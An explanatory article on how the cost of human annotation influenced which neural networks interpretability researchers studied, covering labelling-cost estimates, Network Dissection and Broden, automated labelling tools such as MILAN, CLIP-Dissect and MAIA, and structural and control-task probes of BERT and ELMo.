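# How the cost of human annotation shaped which models interpretability research studied

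## What it costs to describe the parts of a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values automatically, and nobody decides what any one of them is for, so a developer can build a network that recognises birds or writes essays without knowing how it does so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one common way to find out, called reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose a description of what each part does, and test whether the description is right.

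For much of the field's history, people described the parts of networks and tested those descriptions, either directly or by labelling data that a program then used. Their time costs money and a network has a great many parts, so the cost may have led researchers to favor some networks, especially small ones, and questions they could answer with cheap labels. Judging whether it did requires knowing what the work involves and how its cost depends on the network.

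### Parts and labels

The neuron is the smallest part that researchers usually describe. It multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Many image networks repeat the same small computation at every position in the picture, and researchers treat the copies as one channel. A "unit" is any part that someone describes on its own, whether a neuron, a channel or one of the features explained below. The subject model is the network under study.

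A label is a short description in words of what makes a unit active. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a program called MILAN that writes labels automatically, gives the example of a neuron in an image network that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without them. Without a label, a researcher knows only that a numbered neuron produced a large value. The MILAN team used labels for whole networks to search for neurons sensitive to human faces in networks trained on images with blurred faces. They also used labels to find and delete neurons that responded to misleading text in pictures, which made a classifier more reliable.

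Labels need checking because a plausible label is easy to produce and often wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same pattern of activity very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them well.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the subject model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. The features have no names, so someone still has to label them.

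Probing starts with a concept, such as whether a word is a noun, rather than with a part of the network. The researcher gathers examples that people have labelled for the concept and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the subject model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains information about the concept, though the subject model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that building the data for a single concept can take substantial human effort. But the same labelled sentences can be used for small and large models, so the human effort depends on the number of concepts and hardly at all on the size of the network.

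A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. Finding circuits takes more work than labelling units, because researchers must also trace the connections between them. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help to capitalise the next word or to count sentences, and researchers can only tell which from its connections to other units.

### The cost formula

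Labelling cost is the money or working time that it takes to write labels and to check them. When people do the work, it is a product of five quantities:

*labelling cost = units × examples shown per unit × raters × time per judgement × wage*

An example is an image or a passage of text for which the researcher has recorded the unit's activation. A rater is a person who looks at the examples and writes or judges a label. Raters are often crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

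The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, all of which OpenAI later labelled using its model GPT-4. If one person spent two minutes on each neuron instead, enough to read twenty short passages at six seconds each, the work would take 10,240 hours, or about five years of full-time employment. At 15 dollars an hour, the wages would come to 153,600 dollars, or twice that with a second rater.

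The two minutes are an assumption, and the total cost is proportional to them. For comparison, the team that collected MILAN's training data had three crowd workers label each of about 20,000 units, and paid 8 cents per label. The workers saw the 15 images that activated each unit most. Each label took about 30 seconds, so workers earned 9.60 dollars an hour, and the 60,000 labels cost roughly 4,800 dollars before any platform fee. At the same price per label, labeling every neuron in GPT-2 once would cost about 24,600 dollars, a sixth of the estimate above. Reading passages takes longer than looking at images, so two minutes may still be more accurate for a language model. At either price, a large company could pay for the labels, but a single researcher could not easily do so.

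Checking a label can cost far more than writing it, because a thorough check needs many more examples. Researchers usually use only a few. In a crowd study of *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), another automatic method for labelling image networks, three workers per neuron judged how well the label matched the ten images that activated the neuron most strongly. Each judgment paid 5 cents, and the study sampled at most 200 neurons in each of five layers of two networks, so the workers were paid at most 300 dollars in total.

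Testing a neuron's label only on the images that activate it most strongly is cheap but lenient. If a neuron responds to grass near animals, the label "grass" passes because all ten of its strongest images contain grass. Only pictures of empty lawns would show that the label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) names lower cost as one of the main reasons crowd studies look only at the strongest images. Cost therefore changed what researchers asked about a neuron, whether or not it also affected their choice of network.

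In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that comparing one label with one neuron across every image in a data set, with three raters per image, would cost about 600 dollars. MILAN's three labels for a neuron cost 24 cents. They reduced the cost of their whole study from 108,000 dollars to 720 without changing the models they studied. They used a cheap model that matches images to text to help pick the most informative images to show raters, and combined the raters' answers with a statistical rule that allowed for errors, since crowd workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore save money in ways other than choosing a smaller network.

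When a language model does the labelling, the cost depends on the model's price for processing text instead of working time and wages. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier automatic methods would have cost about $200,000. Human labellers would have cost $750,000 at two minutes a feature and $15 an hour.

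More elaborate machine labelling costs more, which offsets some of that saving. A forum post, *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, describes an AI agent that proposes a label, invents new examples to test it and revises it, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, compared with $0.50 for the hypothetical person who spends two minutes on each.

### How the cost grows with the network

A larger network has more neurons to label, but the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The reason lies in the shape of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of *L* layers, and it represents each piece of text by a list of *d* numbers; *L* is the depth and *d* the width. By a common convention each layer contains 4*d* neurons, so that

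*neurons = 4 × L × d*

Each neuron has *d* incoming and *d* outgoing connections, which makes 8*d*² parameters per layer. The attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, adds another 4*d*². The total is the formula in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), which leaves out the tables that turn words into numbers:

*parameters = 12 × L × d²*

Dividing the number of parameters by the number of neurons gives 3*d* parameters per neuron, where *d* is the model's width. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so it has 307,200 neurons and 4,800 parameters per neuron.

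Now let depth grow in proportion to width, so that *L* = *c* × *d* for some constant *c*. Parameters then equal 12*c* × *d*³ and neurons equal 4*c* × *d*². Width is proportional to the cube root of the parameter count, and neurons are proportional to the square of width, so

*neurons ∝ parameters^(2/3)*

A model with eight times the parameters has four times the neurons, so labelling all of them costs four times as much in total but half as much per parameter. For a model a thousand times the size of GPT-2, the neuron count rises a hundredfold to about 31 million, and the labelling cost under the earlier assumptions rises to about 15 million dollars. The cost per million parameters falls from roughly 100 dollars to 10.

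Designers don't have to keep depth and width in proportion. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that, for a fixed number of parameters, performance varies by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. The number of neurons would grow as the square root of the parameter count if designers added only width, and in proportion to the parameter count if they added only depth. Real models can still follow the two-thirds rule closely. In one family of models listed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), depth goes from 3 to 30 and width from 96 to 1,504. The parameter count, again without the word tables, rises about 2,500-fold. The two-thirds rule predicts that the number of neurons would then rise about 184-fold, and depth times width, which tracks that number, rises about 157-fold.

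Whether large models are too expensive to label depends on who is paying. A university group with a fixed budget has to cover the total cost, which rises with model size. A company that has already paid to train the model can compare the cost of labelling with the cost of training, and labelling becomes cheaper relative to training as models grow. With sparse autoencoders, the amount of labelling depends less on model size, because the researcher chooses how many features to train. The 1.5 million features in EleutherAI's estimate are nearly five times the number of neurons in the largest GPT-2.

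### Tests with people and tests without

Long before language models wrote labels, researchers could avoid paying raters by testing explanations without people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divided tests of explanations into three kinds and mentioned cost in describing each.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on real users doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, and the researcher measures whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this gave the most direct evidence and asked the field to respect the time and effort it takes. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, in which lay participants pick the better of two explanations or use an explanation to predict what the model will do. This allows "a bigger subject pool and less expenses",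 because nobody has to pay trained experts. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a formal measure of how well a person would understand the model, such as how few variables it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim found this appealing partly because even simple experiments on people require time, money and ethical approval, which "may be beyond the resources of a machine learning researcher".

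Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation, which replaces human judges with a stand-in, most appropriate once experiments on people have shown that the stand-in is a good one. When a language model scores a neuron's label in place of a crowd worker, the test changes from human-grounded to functionally-grounded, and the score is only as reliable as the evidence that people would agree with it.

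It is hard to tell how often researchers test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of scientific papers for work on explainable AI, a broader field than the study of network parts. They found 18,254 papers, 253 of which had terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing on people. They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had run such a test, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

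That percentage is better read as a lower bound. The search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation", but "study" was not among its terms, so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". It also left out workshop papers and papers in languages other than English. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. They argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 percent. A share of one in five would mean an error of nearly thirtyfold, though most papers would still have no test on people.

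The count also does not show why the omission occurred. Suh and colleagues found that the reasons given in papers were that the method was explainable by design or that its clarity was obvious. They do not list expense as a reason, although they remark that domain experts are hard to assemble.

### Three questions for each case

The rarity of human testing, or of work on large models, is therefore weak evidence about cost unless we know why researchers made those choices. Three questions can help identify their reasons.

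Some papers give cost as a reason for their choice of models. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the conference version of the paper by Oikarinen and colleagues, gives time and budget as the reason its crowd study covered only a few models and layers. This is good evidence that cost limited the choice, though the budget was for checking labels, and the study might have covered more models if it had tested fewer labels on each. Most papers give no reason for their choice of model, which is only weak evidence either way.

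If the cost of labelling had kept researchers on small networks, its fall from 200,000 dollars to a few thousand should have let them move to larger ones fairly soon. If they still studied small networks, something else was probably limiting them. A move to larger models would be harder to attribute to cheap labels, because better open models and faster hardware arrived in the same years.

Access and convenience might explain the choice of models just as well as annotation costs. A researcher can study the inside of a model only with access to its parameters, and the companies that build the most capable models mostly keep those private. Small models also fit on modest hardware and have ready-made software. Some researchers deliberately choose them, much as biologists choose fruit flies. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the ideal model for this purpose is open source, cheap and easy to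 use, and has a training process that others can repeat. They do not list the price of labels. GPT-2 was free to download and small enough for an ordinary laboratory, so it would have been an attractive subject even if labels had cost nothing.

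## Network Dissection: one set of labelled images for many vision networks

In 2015, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had people label the units of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Three raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly, and each wrote a short phrase describing what they saw. Each new network would have required the same work. Zhou, Bau and colleagues wrote in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) that human evaluation does not scale to increasingly large networks such as ResNet, a classifier with up to 152 layers.

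Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had introduced their alternative a few months earlier in *Network Dissection*, which has people label images instead of units. Annotators mark where each concept appears in a collection of images. A program then runs any network on those images and checks which concept's marked regions coincide with each unit's activity.

### The pictures and who marked them

Bau and colleagues merged five existing annotated collections into one, called Broden, instead of commissioning new annotation. Broden covers 1,197 concepts across objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. According to *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019), a later paper that used it, Broden contains over 60,000 images. Most of the annotation labels individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour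 names, so the colour labels took no new human work. To merge the collections' vocabularies, the team combined synonyms, ignored distinctions of position (so a "left front cat leg" counted as both "cat" and "leg"), and kept only concepts with at least ten examples.

One of the five collections, ADE20K, supplied all of Broden's scene concepts and many of its objects and parts. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, report that a single expert outlined and named the objects in its roughly 25,000 images. They valued the consistency this gave. When two outside annotators marked 20 of the same images, they outlined an average of 16 segments per image, compared with the expert's 29, and disagreed with the expert on 58.5 and 75 percent of the pixels. When the expert annotated 61 images again after six months, 82.4 percent of the pixels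 received the same label as before.

The expert was very probably Adela Barriuso, one of the paper's authors. *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012) gives her account of labelling SUN, an earlier collection that supplied some of ADE20K's pictures. Barriuso owned a small clothing shop in Palma de Mallorca and had no training in computer vision. She drew outlines between customers, during a working day that ran from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m., and by 2012 she had labelled more than 250,000 objects. English was not her first language, so she kept notebooks of object names, sorted by topic, to keep her labels consistent.

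Barriuso also admits that she generally skipped pictures that looked difficult, often because she did not know what the objects were called, as in photographs of laboratories. She never labelled things behind glass doors. If she kept these habits for ADE20K, they became part of the standard researchers later used to judge neural networks, because Network Dissection can only match a unit to something a person has marked.

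Bau and colleagues do not say how much the annotation they reused cost. ADE20K averages 19.5 objects per image, or about 490,000 outlines in total. If each outline took 30 seconds, the work would take about 4,100 hours and cost roughly $61,000 at the $15 an hour assumed earlier. The 30 seconds is a guess, and probably too low for a tree or a handrail.

### Matching a unit to a concept

Network Dissection applies to convolutional networks, whose units are channels. A channel's activations at all positions in a picture form a grid called an activation map. The program labels a channel in four steps:

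1. It runs the network on every picture in Broden and records the channel's activation maps.
2. It finds the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the collection.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's active area.
4. It compares the active area with the pixels that people marked for each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU).

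For unit *k* and concept *c*, the score is

*IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|*

where *M(k, x)* is the unit's active area in picture *x*, *L(c, x)* is the area marked as the concept, and the vertical bars count pixels. The sums run over all pictures that have annotation of the concept's type. The top of the fraction counts pixels that lie in both areas, and the bottom counts pixels that lie in at least one. Bau and colleagues accepted a match if the score exceeded 0.04, and gave each unit its highest-scoring concept as a label.

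Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit's active area adds up to 10,000 pixels.

| Concept | Pixels marked as the concept | Pixels in both areas | Pixels in either area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 24,000 | 3,000 | 31,000 | 0.097 |
| Snout | 2,000 | 900 | 11,100 | 0.081 |
| Grass | 90,000 | 3,500 | 96,500 | 0.036 |

The unit's label is "dog". The unit overlaps more with grass than with dogs, but grass covers so much of the pictures that the score for grass falls below the cutoff. "Snout" passes the cutoff but scores lower than "dog".

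A cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because the unit is active at only 0.5 percent of positions. If a concept covered 5 percent of all pixels, a unit that responded only to that concept would score just 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed how many units received labels but did not change the ranking of the networks.

### Labels that someone had already paid for

Testing another network this way takes computing time but no annotation. Bau and colleagues tested 24 networks of four designs: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and ResNet. One was an untrained AlexNet with random parameters. Of the other 23, some had learned to recognise objects from the ImageNet collection and others scenes from the Places collection. Ten were AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by colouring in grey pictures. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later added a fifth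 design, DenseNet.

Network Dissection compared the networks by counting how many different concepts the units in each one's last convolutional layer matched. ResNet matched the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places matched more than networks trained on ImageNet.

Paying people to label the roughly 13,000 units in the last convolutional layers of the 24 networks would have cost about 3,100 dollars, based on the 24 cents per unit that the MILAN team later paid for three labels. That is a small fraction of the estimate for drawing ADE20K's outlines. Broden was cheaper mainly because other projects had already paid for it.

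Reusing the labelled images saved more work in experiments that measured one network many times. Bau and colleagues followed AlexNet through its training and found that units for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps. They also tested whether individual units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do, by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with such mixtures. The next layer can undo this change, so it need not affect the network's outputs, but the mixtures matched 80 percent fewer concepts. Without the labelled images, people would have had to label a new set of units for every stage of training and every random mixture. The images therefore made it practical to study how meaningful units arise, as well as which networks have them.

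### Concepts that nobody had outlined

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it responds to a clear concept missing from Broden. People labelled one unit "horizontal lines", but the program labelled it "crosswalk". People disagreed with the program most often in early layers, which respond to simple shapes and patterns. Crowd raters accepted the program's labels for only 37 percent of the meaningful units in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, compared with 71 percent in its last.

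Broden's vocabulary may also have favoured networks trained on Places over those trained on ImageNet. It includes the names of 267 of the 365 scene categories in one version of Places, according to *CLIP-Dissect*, but lacks ImageNet's class names. Networks trained on Places may therefore have had more chances to match a label. Bau and colleagues suggested another explanation, that training on Places produces more object detectors because a scene contains many objects.

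Adding a concept meant marking its pixels in many pictures, so researchers first tried to make more labels from the existing annotation. In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas introduced Compositional Explanations, which joins concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to make labels such as "dog or cat". Joining Broden's 1,197 concepts in pairs with "and" alone gives about 716,000 labels. The extra labels required more computing time. In a comparison in *CLIP-Dissect*, labelling five layers of a 50-layer ResNet took more than 14 hours with Compositional Explanations and more than 4 with Network Dissection.

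Also in 2020, the Network Dissection team published a version that replaced human outlines with those from a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects in pictures. The model could mark new pictures, but only with concepts for which people had outlined training examples. Like the original, this version needed pictures with marked regions, so researchers could not use it to study networks that process text.

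### From crowd descriptions to pretrained models

MILAN did away with the fixed list of concepts, because it learned from descriptions that crowd workers wrote in their own words. As *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* explains, it takes the pictures *E* that activate a new unit most and looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

*log p(d | E) − λ × log p(d)*

The first term is higher when people are more likely to write the description for those pictures. The second subtracts λ = 0.2 times the same quantity for units in general, which penalizes vague labels that would fit almost anything.

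The units that the crowd workers labelled came from seven networks. Four were versions of AlexNet and ResNet, which Network Dissection had covered. Two were versions of BigGAN, which generates images, and the seventh was DINO, a transformer that processes images. For DINO, the workers labelled only the first 100 neurons in each of 12 layers. Even the smallest DINO transformer has 18,432 of these neurons, almost as many as the 20,000 units in the whole data set. Collecting three labels for each of the remaining neurons would have added about 4,100 dollars to a bill of 4,800. The MILAN team does not say why it stopped at 100, but cost is a plausible reason.

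The descriptions proved useful well beyond the networks they came from. After training only on convolutional networks, MILAN scored 0.34 for sentence similarity to people's descriptions of DINO neurons, close to the 0.35 it scored on AlexNet units after training on ResNet. For the study of blurred faces, the team labelled units in 12 classifier designs, each trained both with and without blurring, without collecting new crowd labels. *DeViL* (2023) reused the same descriptions to train a later labelling model. Still, *CoSy* (2024) points out that needing such a data set limits MILAN on tasks that the data do not cover.

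*CLIP-Dissect* requires no human descriptions of units. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, which can score how well any phrase fits any picture. The program scores each picture in an unlabelled collection for how well it fits each of 20,000 common English words. It also records how strongly the unit responds to each picture, then picks the word whose scores follow those responses most closely. Labelling five layers of the 50-layer ResNet took less than 4 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN. *CLIP-Dissect* also reports a test on output units, where the correct label is the name of the class. With both methods choosing from Broden's concepts, it labelled 58 percent of the units correctly, compared with 44 percent for Network Dissection.

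CLIP learned from text that people had attached to pictures for other purposes, so the labels still depend on human work. The method performs poorly on images that CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical ones. The team applied it mainly to ResNets with 50 and 18 layers and showed that it also worked on a vision transformer.

Cheap labels could still leave most of a unit's behaviour undescribed. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel of the 50-layer ResNet in turn and measured how the network's predictions changed. The 15 pictures that MILAN uses accounted for 0.26 percent of an average unit's effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses accounted for 1.5 percent. Oikarinen and Weng instead described each unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its activations on all pictures. This requires labels for which concepts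 each picture contains. Since more human labels can be expensive, they mostly took these labels from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) also automated the experimenter's work. Their agent, MAIA, is a model that handles text and pictures and can use tools. It looks at the pictures that activate a unit most, proposes a label, generates or edits pictures to test the label, and revises it. For instance, if a unit seems to respond to grass near animals, MAIA can remove the animals and measure the unit again. The team tested MAIA on several trained vision networks and on artificial neurons with known descriptions, and found its labels comparable to those of expert human experimenters.

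MAIA was built to improve on the quality of earlier automated methods. According to MIT CSAIL's project page for *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, models such as MILAN examine a limited set of inputs and are often imprecise. MAIA originally used GPT-4 Vision for labelling, but later teams used other models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) ran a version of MAIA on local models, with 25 rounds of experiments per unit, and extended it to a new kind of subject, features from sparse autoencoders trained on vision models.

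### Cost and the choice of networks

Zhou, Bau and colleagues said they developed their method partly because human evaluation scales poorly. They included the 152-layer ResNet from the start, so this problem did not confine them to small networks. That ResNet has far more units to label than AlexNet, although it has about 60 million parameters, roughly as many as AlexNet and fewer than half as many as VGG.

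Later savings on annotation did not lead researchers to study larger networks. CLIP-Dissect removed the need for new human labels in 2022, but the two networks it mainly studied have only about 26 million and 12 million parameters. Oikarinen and Weng were still studying the larger of the two in 2024. The newer methods were also applied to different kinds of networks, including image generators and vision transformers. MILAN's team paid for new crowd labels to do this, so the cost of annotation had not ruled those networks out.

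Convenience better explains why researchers kept using the 50-layer ResNet. Anyone can download it, it runs on a single graphics processor, and using the same network makes it easier to compare new methods with older ones. The cost of annotation had more influence on which concepts researchers could find. Network Dissection could find only concepts that people had already marked in images, usually for some other purpose. Researchers who wanted to study language models needed annotated text instead.

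## Grammar annotations and the study of BERT

Linguists had labelled a lot of text long before interpretability researchers needed it. The Penn Treebank, published in 1993, marks the grammatical structure of tens of thousands of English sentences and the part of speech of every word in them. When Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers could immediately test it against labels that somebody had already paid for, as long as their questions were about English grammar.

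BERT is a transformer that Google trained on 3.3 billion words of English, mainly by having it guess hidden words. BERT-base has 12 layers and a width of 768, and BERT-large has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. By the formula given earlier, they have about 85 million and 300 million parameters, not counting the word tables.

### How a probe uses labelled text

Researchers call the list of numbers that represents a word a vector, and each layer of a language model computes a new one. Probes predict labels from these vectors. To find out whether a layer contains information about parts of speech, a researcher would:

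1. take sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on;
2. run the model on them, without changing its parameters, and save the layer's vectors;
3. train the probe on most of the sentences to predict each word's label from its vector;
4. measure how often the probe is right on the remaining sentences.

Training and testing a probe both require labels. They also require examples that lack the property being probed for, and these take some care to choose. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians' names. If the other examples are random words, the probe may only learn to recognise people's names, because few random words are names.

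Treebanks, which are collections of sentences with a parse tree for each one, supply labels of this kind for grammar. The type of tree that matters most here is the dependency tree, which links every word except one to a parent, the word it depends on. Drawing these trees takes training, because an annotator has to know the rules for linking words and for telling apart parts of speech, and the Penn Treebank distinguishes 45 of them.

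Researchers who probed BERT paid none of the cost of annotating the Penn Treebank. Its usual training portion has 39,832 sentences. At two minutes per sentence, one pass over them would take about 1,300 hours and cost roughly 20,000 dollars at the 15 dollars an hour assumed earlier. The two-minute figure is a guess, and the estimate leaves out designing the scheme, training the annotators and checking their work.

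The labels already available shaped the tests that researchers built. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) built a suite of probing tasks and tried it on four language models. The tasks came from the traditional language-processing pipeline, a series of steps, such as finding parts of speech and then parsing, for which the field had been collecting labelled text for years.

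### Looking for whole parse trees

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's vectors contain entire parse trees. They defined the distance between two words as the number of links on the path between them in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence. Given all the distances, one can redraw the tree by joining the words that are one link apart.

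The probe is a matrix *B* that transforms the vectors. Hewitt and Manning wanted the squared distance between two transformed vectors to equal the distance between the words in the tree:

*d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))*

Here *h_i* and *h_j* are the vectors of the two words. Training looks for the *B* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

*Σ_s (1/|s|²) × Σ_i,j |d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|*

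The outer sum runs over the training sentences *s*, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, and *d_T* is the distance in the linguists' tree. For a new sentence, the program computes all the distances, joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and counts how many links match the linguists' tree.

With vectors from the 15th layer of BERT-large, 82.5 percent of the links were correct. The best layer of BERT-base gave 79.8 percent, and ELMo, a slightly older model of a different design, gave 77.0 percent. Some of this accuracy is easy to get. Linking each word to the next one is right 48.9 percent of the time, and a version of ELMo with random parameters in its upper layer reached 59.8 percent. BERT-large scored about 23 points higher than that version, and the difference reflects what it had learned about combining words. The matrix could also shrink each vector to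 between 64 and 128 numbers without losing accuracy, so the information about trees takes up a small part of the vector.

Hewitt and Manning developed their hypotheses on ELMo and applied them unchanged to BERT. They needed no further annotation to study BERT, which had a different design, or to go from BERT-base to BERT-large.

The probe tests a strict hypothesis about distances, so its score understates how much grammar a program can extract from the vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) reports that a simple parser recovered more links than the probe in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English.

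### Eight tasks, layer by layer

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used eight tasks from the probing suite to find where in BERT different kinds of information appear. Five of the tasks used one English collection, OntoNotes, which is annotated for parts of speech, phrases, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). A sixth, on dependency links, used the English Web Treebank, and the last two, both about meaning, used smaller data sets.

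For each task they measured the layers in two ways. One probe received a weighted average of all layers and learned the weights during training. The average layer number under those weights, Σ *ℓ* × *s(ℓ)*, shows which layers the probe relied on. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain Δ(*ℓ*) in score when layer *ℓ* was added. The gains give an expected layer:

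*expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)*

In a hypothetical example where layer 1 adds 10 points, layer 2 adds 6 and layer 3 adds 4, the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 4) / 20 = 1.7.

By both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependency links, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing programs carried out these steps in the same order. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. BERT-base and BERT-large showed roughly the same order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

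Individual sentences could depart from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Probes on later layers identified it as the thing being "smoked", and the label then changed to an organisation, the sports team.

Tenney and colleagues caution that a probe can miss a pattern that is present. Their tasks also covered only steps that linguists had already named and annotated, so the study could show that BERT follows the traditional order of those steps but could not identify any others.

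### Trees for other languages

Both experiments needed only English text. To repeat them in other languages, researchers turned mostly to Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks that applies one set of labels to many languages. Google had released a multilingual BERT, and *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) extended the structural probe to it. According to the overview in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a single probe could recover tree distances in all the languages tested, which suggests that the model represents their grammar in a shared way. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) extended the layer study to multilingual BERT and to BERTje, a Dutch model.

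Researchers studied languages with little annotated text later. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) relies on MasakhaPOS, a collection of African-language text labelled with parts of speech, and appeared seven years after BERT. The shortage of treebanks was not the only cause of the delay, since English also had more researchers and more models. But multilingual models were free to download, so the delay is hard to blame on access to models.

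A treebank also reflects its makers' decisions about grammar. In the tree for the chef sentence, "store" depends on "to", which depends on "went". Universal Dependencies would link "store" directly to "went", putting it one step closer to "chef". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* describes a comparison of Universal Dependencies with a variant that makes different choices. ELMo and BERT scored better on Universal Dependencies in most languages. The score clearly depends on which annotation a researcher has, though it would be rash to conclude that the models have learned one theory of grammar rather than the other.

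### Whether the probe learns the labels itself

A probe is trained on thousands of labelled words, so it could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, and high accuracy would then reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, keeping that label wherever the word appeared, and retraining the probe. Since the random labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only succeed by memorising which word got which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones.

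The test used the first layer of ELMo and labels from the Penn Treebank. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, while the larger probes add a layer of artificial neurons between the vector and the output.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
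| With a layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the one with 1,000 neurons can memorise nearly any labels. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently from accuracy. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect that it makes the word easier to identify.

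The random labels cost nothing to produce, and the test's results gave researchers a reason to use less annotation for part-of-speech probes. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on 4,000 and 400 sentences as well as the full 39,832, and found that smaller training sets made part-of-speech probes more selective while keeping them accurate. At two minutes per sentence, labelling 4,000 sentences would cost about 2,000 dollars, which many university groups could afford for a new language. Probes for dependency links, however, became much less accurate with less data.

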